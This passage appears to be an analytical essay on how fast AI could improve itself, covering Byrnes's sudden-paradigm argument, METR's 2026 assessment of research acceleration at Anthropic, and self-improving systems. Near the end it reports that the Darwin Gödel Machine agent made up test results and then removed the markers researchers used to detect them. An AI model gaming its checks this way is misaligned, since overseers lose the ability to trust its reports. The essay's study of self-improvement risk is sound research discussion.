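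None of this requires recursive self-improvement. In terms of Bostrom's formula, people who expect a rapid takeoff from language models usually think improvements will be hard to find but that AI will put enormous effort into finding them. Byrnes thinks improvements to the new method will be easy to find, so a few people can find them. The AI could later do AI research too, but by then it would already be like an army of superfast copies of John von Neumann, and its research would only shorten an already short period. If he is right, one insight is nearly enough by itself, and it hardly matters whether k is above 1.

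### Why nobody has found it yet

Christiano's argument for gradual progress implies that people would already have found an idea this valuable. Byrnes concedes that people rarely miss a very profitable breakthrough for years and then make it suddenly, but he gives examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These show that people can overlook an easy idea, but nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve suitcases. A closer example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Byrnes says researchers were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

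He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. A $1 million prize has not produced a proof, and he is unsure whether billions of dollars would have. He does not think this means the proof has to be complicated, since many proofs are "elegant in hindsight" but take a lot of work to discover.

Seventeen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. Anthropic had asked Claude for a proof in August, but Claude failed and produced a related result instead. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported then that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the November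 proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On November 21, independent mathematicians announced that it had passed several proof-checkers.

The proof supports Byrnes's case in one way, by suggesting that a missing learning algorithm might turn up just as abruptly. The problem had been open for 167 years, and three months before the proof, a respected magazine reported no progress at all.

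The proof gives less support to his idea that the answer may be simple. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may still find something short in the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, which sounds more promising for a simple answer than 17 million lines.

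Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which wins no prize until it is complete, a better learning algorithm might be worth billions of dollars even when half finished. Christiano's argument is about inventions that are useful before they are finished, so the analogy with an unsolved problem in mathematics does little to answer it.

### Language models as rivals and as discoverers

Byrnes says little about the possibility that language models will reach superintelligence before anyone finds another method. He thinks they will not, and wrote in 2025 that people would find out "quite soon". One commenter on the essay disagreed, estimating that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65 percent chance it will basically be a scaled-up language model. The commenter's rough guess for superintelligence was 30 percent.

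Other people object that AI will discover the new paradigm itself, making it just one more step in the gradual automation of research. Byrnes replied that language models would help, but only as search engines and programming libraries do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes his reply hard to defend. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is more than a search engine does. Byrnes has since argued that AI's results in mathematics stay within ideas that people had already developed. That may be true of this result too, but it is hard to tell without a proof that people can read.

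Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof step by step. Researchers have to train a new learning algorithm to find out whether it works, and AI has been much less impressive at inventing training methods. However, if Byrnes is right that the new kind of AI needs little compute, each test would need little too, and a company with 100,000 chips could have its AI systems try out 100,000 small designs at once. That would make language models more likely to find the method. But he also claims that the new AI looks unimpressive until it is nearly finished. If so, the tests would give little sign of which designs were getting closer, and language models might not find it.

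Byrnes also says he is not sure he cares who finds it, since he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But who finds it could greatly affect when it is found. If AI made this research ten times faster, the wait of 5 to 25 years would shrink to between 6 months and 2.5 years. The new AI would also arrive in a world where other AI was already doing original science, which is quite different from the world "not wildly different from today's" that he expects.

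### What would keep progress gradual

Byrnes asks people who expect a gradual takeoff to explain what would let the new AI do impressive work yet keep it from superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what would. Any one easy improvement, such as running the AI faster, might come early and make up for weaknesses elsewhere, so it need not cause a jump later, but he argues that this cannot be true of every improvement.

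On computational efficiency, Greenblatt expects the first versions of such an AI to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses over a lifetime to match top experts, though they would be better than people at some tasks. If so, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a large cluster would have trained a system that could do big parts of AI research.

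This is a good answer, because closing a thousandfold gap in efficiency takes time. It would take more than six years at threefold progress a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, and three years at tenfold. Both are longer than Byrnes allows. But clusters large enough for a much less efficient version already exist. On Byrnes's figures, a method a thousand times less efficient than the brain-like one would need about as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2022, and several companies could pay for that immediately. Greenblatt's bottleneck would certainly put the breakthrough beyond a small project in a basement. Whether it would also make the takeoff gradual depends on how much the inefficient version could do.

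In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that such a gap might never appear. He thinks researchers using a new method soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. His example is the modest gain he credits to better learning algorithms since the transformer, though he says such an analogy is not very strong evidence either way. His count also starts after the transformer was invented, so it leaves out the worse versions that came first, the far less efficient language models built from LSTMs.

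Another commenter thought the bottleneck could be the number of ideas needed. Evolution proceeds by small changes that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that helped on their own. If there were 20 such parts, finding the first few might give researchers an AGI that was very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled person, and finding the rest could take years.

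Someone replied with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The same could happen to researchers who copy the brain this way. They could also build something cruder that works, and a company that wanted to show results would have good reason to.

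Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions of the new method with imitation of human text, which would make those versions useful sooner and the takeoff more gradual. Byrnes doubts this would help. He imagines giving a woman a device that makes her repeat whatever she has heard other people say in the same situation, and thinks she would learn less. But developers could use human text less crudely than that. The first AlphaGo started from human games and still beat professionals.

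AlphaZero, Byrnes's preferred comparison, learned without human games, but it didn't improve instantly either. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman performance would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. A company with a data centre could manage that increase much more easily than someone with a single graphics card.

### Whether researchers already have the brain's method

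Cannell doubts that a much better algorithm exists. He argues that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years searching for ways to build a brain and reached similar solutions in several separate lineages, and that researchers have now rediscovered that solution in neural networks that learn to predict the world. He adds that chip makers increasingly design their products for current methods, so a radically different method would also have to run well on hardware that wasn't built for it. He concludes that "giant inscrutable matrices" are probably about the best possible approach.

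A commenter on Byrnes's essay took a similar position and quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter pointed out that several quite different designs now perform about as well as the transformer, but not much better. This could mean they are all near a real limit. Another reader noted that the limit could equally be one of the general approach these designs share.

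A reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, thought the cortex did roughly what a transformer does, though perhaps more efficiently. On that view, language models lack the equivalent of the brain's deeper parts, and AGI would be a language model with some additions. Byrnes answered a similar suggestion by saying AI companies already know about those parts and use whatever is useful.

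People need far less text than language models do, which suggests that something important is left to discover. It does not show that the discovery would take effect all at once, or run on one graphics card. The commenter who favoured language models gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top chips would be the first to build powerful AI and would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. The commenter also gave a 10 percent chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility. Such a jump would be enormous, though much smaller than the one Byrnes describes.

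### Others who think something is missing

Genewein and colleagues write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that present methods will not reach human-level AGI, though they cite no survey. They list three missing ingredients: much longer working memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and better decisions in changing situations. Large teams are already working on all three. Genewein and colleagues call these evolutions of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure, which might bring big savings in data or energy. The consensus view is therefore a much weaker claim than Byrnes's, since several known problems with many people working on them are more likely to yield a series of improvements than one sudden leap.

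Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the company Safe Superintelligence, holds a view closer to Byrnes's. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He thought the models generalised far worse than people, and that making them 100 times larger would not transform everything. He expected an AI that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years, close to Byrnes's range. He also said he had opinions about what was missing but could not discuss them freely. His reticence suggests that outsiders might not hear about the idea for some time if a small company found it, though it is not evidence that he is right.

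Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on a missing idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI in their main scenario resembles the chatbots of the time but has a better long-term memory, gains more from running on many chips at once, and does most of its reasoning in numbers instead of words. Its makers build it by improving existing methods. In 2008 Yudkowsky had thought a human-level mind might fit on a desktop computer, but the AI in the book runs in a very large data centre.

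## 2026: What has been measured inside AI companies

Language models already seem to help with research at Anthropic a good deal more than search engines and programming libraries do. Byrnes expected them to help no more than those tools. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a small METR team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use, and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models.

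METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the judgement was not unanimous and that a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team.

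### How solid the doubling is

The measured part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a period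 before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

One good idea could produce a single jump in scores without any feedback, so it matters whether the faster pace has lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. But the unreleased models' scores continue the faster trend, which is evidence against a single jump.

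METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

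Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

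Anthropic had been more cautious. In a public document from August, the company credited AI with a substantial speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version said the factor was plausibly above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had complained in May that an earlier risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

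### Whether an insight started it

The published evidence points to gradual automation. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports how much code each of its engineers merged into its software per day. That amount hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the steady rise doesn't look like the result of a single discovery.

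An insight may still have made the newer acceleration possible. Epoch AI found that progress had already sped up around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes most of that earlier acceleration, and the newer one is in addition to it. But models that can work through long programming tasks owe a lot to reasoning training. Plausibly, a single idea made useful research assistants possible, and automation then spread task by task. Anthropic could also have redacted a large recent idea.

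### Why twice the pace can still run down

Feedback can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. Let m stand for the further progress that each unit of progress brings about by improving AI's help with research. As in Fermi's reactor, one unit then leads to 1/(1 − m) units in all if m is below 1. If staff and chips keep growing at their old rates and m stays constant, progress settles at that multiple of the pace it would have had without feedback:

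| m | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

An m of 0.5 is therefore enough to double the pace. If Anthropic stopped hiring people and adding chips, its progress would gradually fade, even though AI was doing much of the work. Once AI does all the research, m equals r, so the threshold is the usual r = 1.

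Cunningham and colleagues got a very similar value for m, nearly 0.5, from the speed-ups that Anthropic's engineers reported. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cunningham and colleagues thought the reported speed-ups were too high, and because Anthropic's pace may not have settled. If m is still rising, the current pace is a poor guide to the future pace. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.8 would make progress two and a half times as fast.

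### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks the effect on researchers must be far larger than a doubling. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps.

AI capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If methods used to supply half of all progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not speed up, researchers' output has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which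 brings Cotra's estimate of the required rise in output to about tenfold.

This agrees well with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But the staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. So a researcher who works 12 times as fast probably produces less than 12 times as much useful research.

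Cotra then supposes that the acceleration compounds: better AI speeds up researchers more, and they build still better AI sooner. A naive extrapolation on this assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. How quickly the pace rises depends on how much progress it takes to double it again. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the next doubling takes two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which Anthropic now makes in 12 months:

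| Progress needed for each doubling of the pace, compared with the last | Length of the next three doublings, in months |
|---|---|
| the same | 12, 6, 3 |
| twice as much | 12, 12, 12 |
| four times as much | 12, 24, 48 |

In the first case the pace reaches infinity in two years, in the second it grows exponentially, and in the third it rises more and more slowly. Anthropic's data cover about one doubling of the pace, so they fit all three. Cotra's forecast needs something like the first case or faster, but the assessment gives little evidence for choosing that case. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR looked for obstacles and found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details.

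The step about experimental compute is the most doubtful. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To make software progress 2.5 times as fast, labour has to rise 5.3-fold on its own, or threefold if research compute also doubles. Allowing for such growth in compute, Tadepalli credits AI with less than half of the acceleration, rather than 80 percent. If labour and compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration, and 55 percent of 80 is 44.

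METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but that does not settle how much compute went into experiments. A software intelligence explosion has to keep going on a fixed stock of chips, so any part of the acceleration that depended on new chips could not continue. This is true even though AI may deserve credit for the extra spending, if the chips were worth buying only because AI could use them.

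Some forecasters have nevertheless changed their dates substantially. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now expect AI that could entirely replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

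One of their methods extends the recent trend in a straight line and gets there by the end of 2027, even if automation brings no further speed-up. Another extends the speed-ups that staff report and gives mid-2028. So their conclusion depends less on compounding than Cotra's does. But it is not independent support for a fast takeoff, because METR's report was their largest single source.

### Naam's case that the feedback is too weak

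The futurist Ramez Naam had reached the opposite conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. If strength means m, his estimate puts m between 0.1 and 0.2, enough to speed up progress by only 11 to 25 percent. A 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI would put m at about 0.4. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless METR overestimated AI's contribution or the feedback at Anthropic is unusually strong.

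Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields. The feedback can still be weak, because it depends on how good AI is at AI research, and a program that beats everyone at chess does nothing to improve the next chess program.

He argues next that real research is harder than benchmarks. There is good evidence for this even in programming, the field where AI is strongest. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' code changes that had passed a standard test's automatic checks. METR's finding of a doubled pace also applies to well-specified tasks, so it does not refute this objection.

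He next argues that large increases in measures such as code output bring sharply diminishing returns in AI progress. Anthropic's figures show eight times as much code and a reported twelvefold speed-up, but only about twice the progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise in code still implies that AI makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. But each step from code to productivity to better models loses much of the gain, so forecasts based on the amount of code will be far too high.

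Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens this argument without refuting it. Progress at Anthropic has very probably sped up, but one year of faster progress is not runaway acceleration, and the speedup is only 10 percent at the low end of METR's range.

Three of Naam's arguments describe the same difficulty. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra agrees, and says that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. They disagree about how fast that help will grow. Naam thinks OpenAI's data show that the feedback loop is weak, while Cotra relies on a report about Anthropic. The two companies may simply differ, which would be consistent with METR's lower figure for all developers combined.

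Naam asks for better data and says he is open to breakthroughs that could change his conclusions. An insight that let AI do a kind of research it now does badly could raise m quickly. His estimate would then no longer apply, because it is based on the systems of September 2026.

### Whether AI can supply the ideas

The evidence from Anthropic is mostly about running experiments faster, which is different from having better ideas. As Brinsa points out, even a clear experimental result does not determine which experiment to run next.

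According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". Lifland and colleagues' estimate was more generous. They kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched METR's estimates. In the typical run, AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth doing, matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. But they inferred this from the speed-up and did not test AI's ideas. So the evidence that AI speeds up research is much stronger than the evidence that it can find a decisive insight.

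That distinction may matter less than it seems, because a company that can test ten times as many of its researchers' ideas may find a major one sooner, even if no AI thought of it.

### Systems that improve their own machinery

Two AI systems from 2025 automated a small part of the work of improving AI. One of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, uses Gemini language models to write changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into later prompts as starting points. AlphaEvolve found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. It also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

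Gemini was therefore speeding up the training of its own successor, but only slightly. If every pass through the loop cut training time by another 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 passes. The developers said each pass took months. AlphaEvolve is also limited to problems where a program can score the answer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, is closer to EURISKO. It is a programming agent that rewrites its own code, including the tools it uses to edit files and how it plans its work. Each new version attempts a set of programming problems, and the system keeps an archive of working versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a test in several programming languages.

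Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, warn that a better agent is not necessarily better at producing further improvements. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running a version in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its successors became. That version improved less, so the rewritten agents were better at rewriting, and this is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement.

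The agent's underlying language model never changed, so the agent could only make better use of abilities the model already had. One run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. New language models have since raised scores on the same test much further than the agent's rewriting did. The agent also cheated, as EURISKO had. When the researchers asked it to stop making up results for tests it had not run, one version removed the markers they used to detect made-up results.

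### What researchers expected a year earlier

The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 largely foresaw this order of events. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first becomes good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the overall direction, and finally runs whole research projects. None of these steps requires a sudden discovery. One scientist at a leading company thought a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good at ML R&D". METR's findings at Anthropic a year later suggest that the gap between coding and research is wider than that scientist thought.

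Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed much less about what would happen once AI could work as an autonomous developer, the stage that determines whether the feedback sustains itself.

Seventeen interviewees also expected companies to increasingly reserve their most advanced programming and research models for themselves or for governments. The most common reason was that releasing such a model would help competitors. Ten mentioned the shortage of compute, since chips serving customers cannot be used for research at the same time. Ten thought the need for revenue would push companies to release their models, and a startup founder said that holding a model back was expensive when a company had to raise another $20 billion every year.

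Both pressures were visible at Anthropic in 2026. It sold access to powerful models, but its staff also used newer ones that the public had not seen, including at least one that the company never released. Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest of these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.
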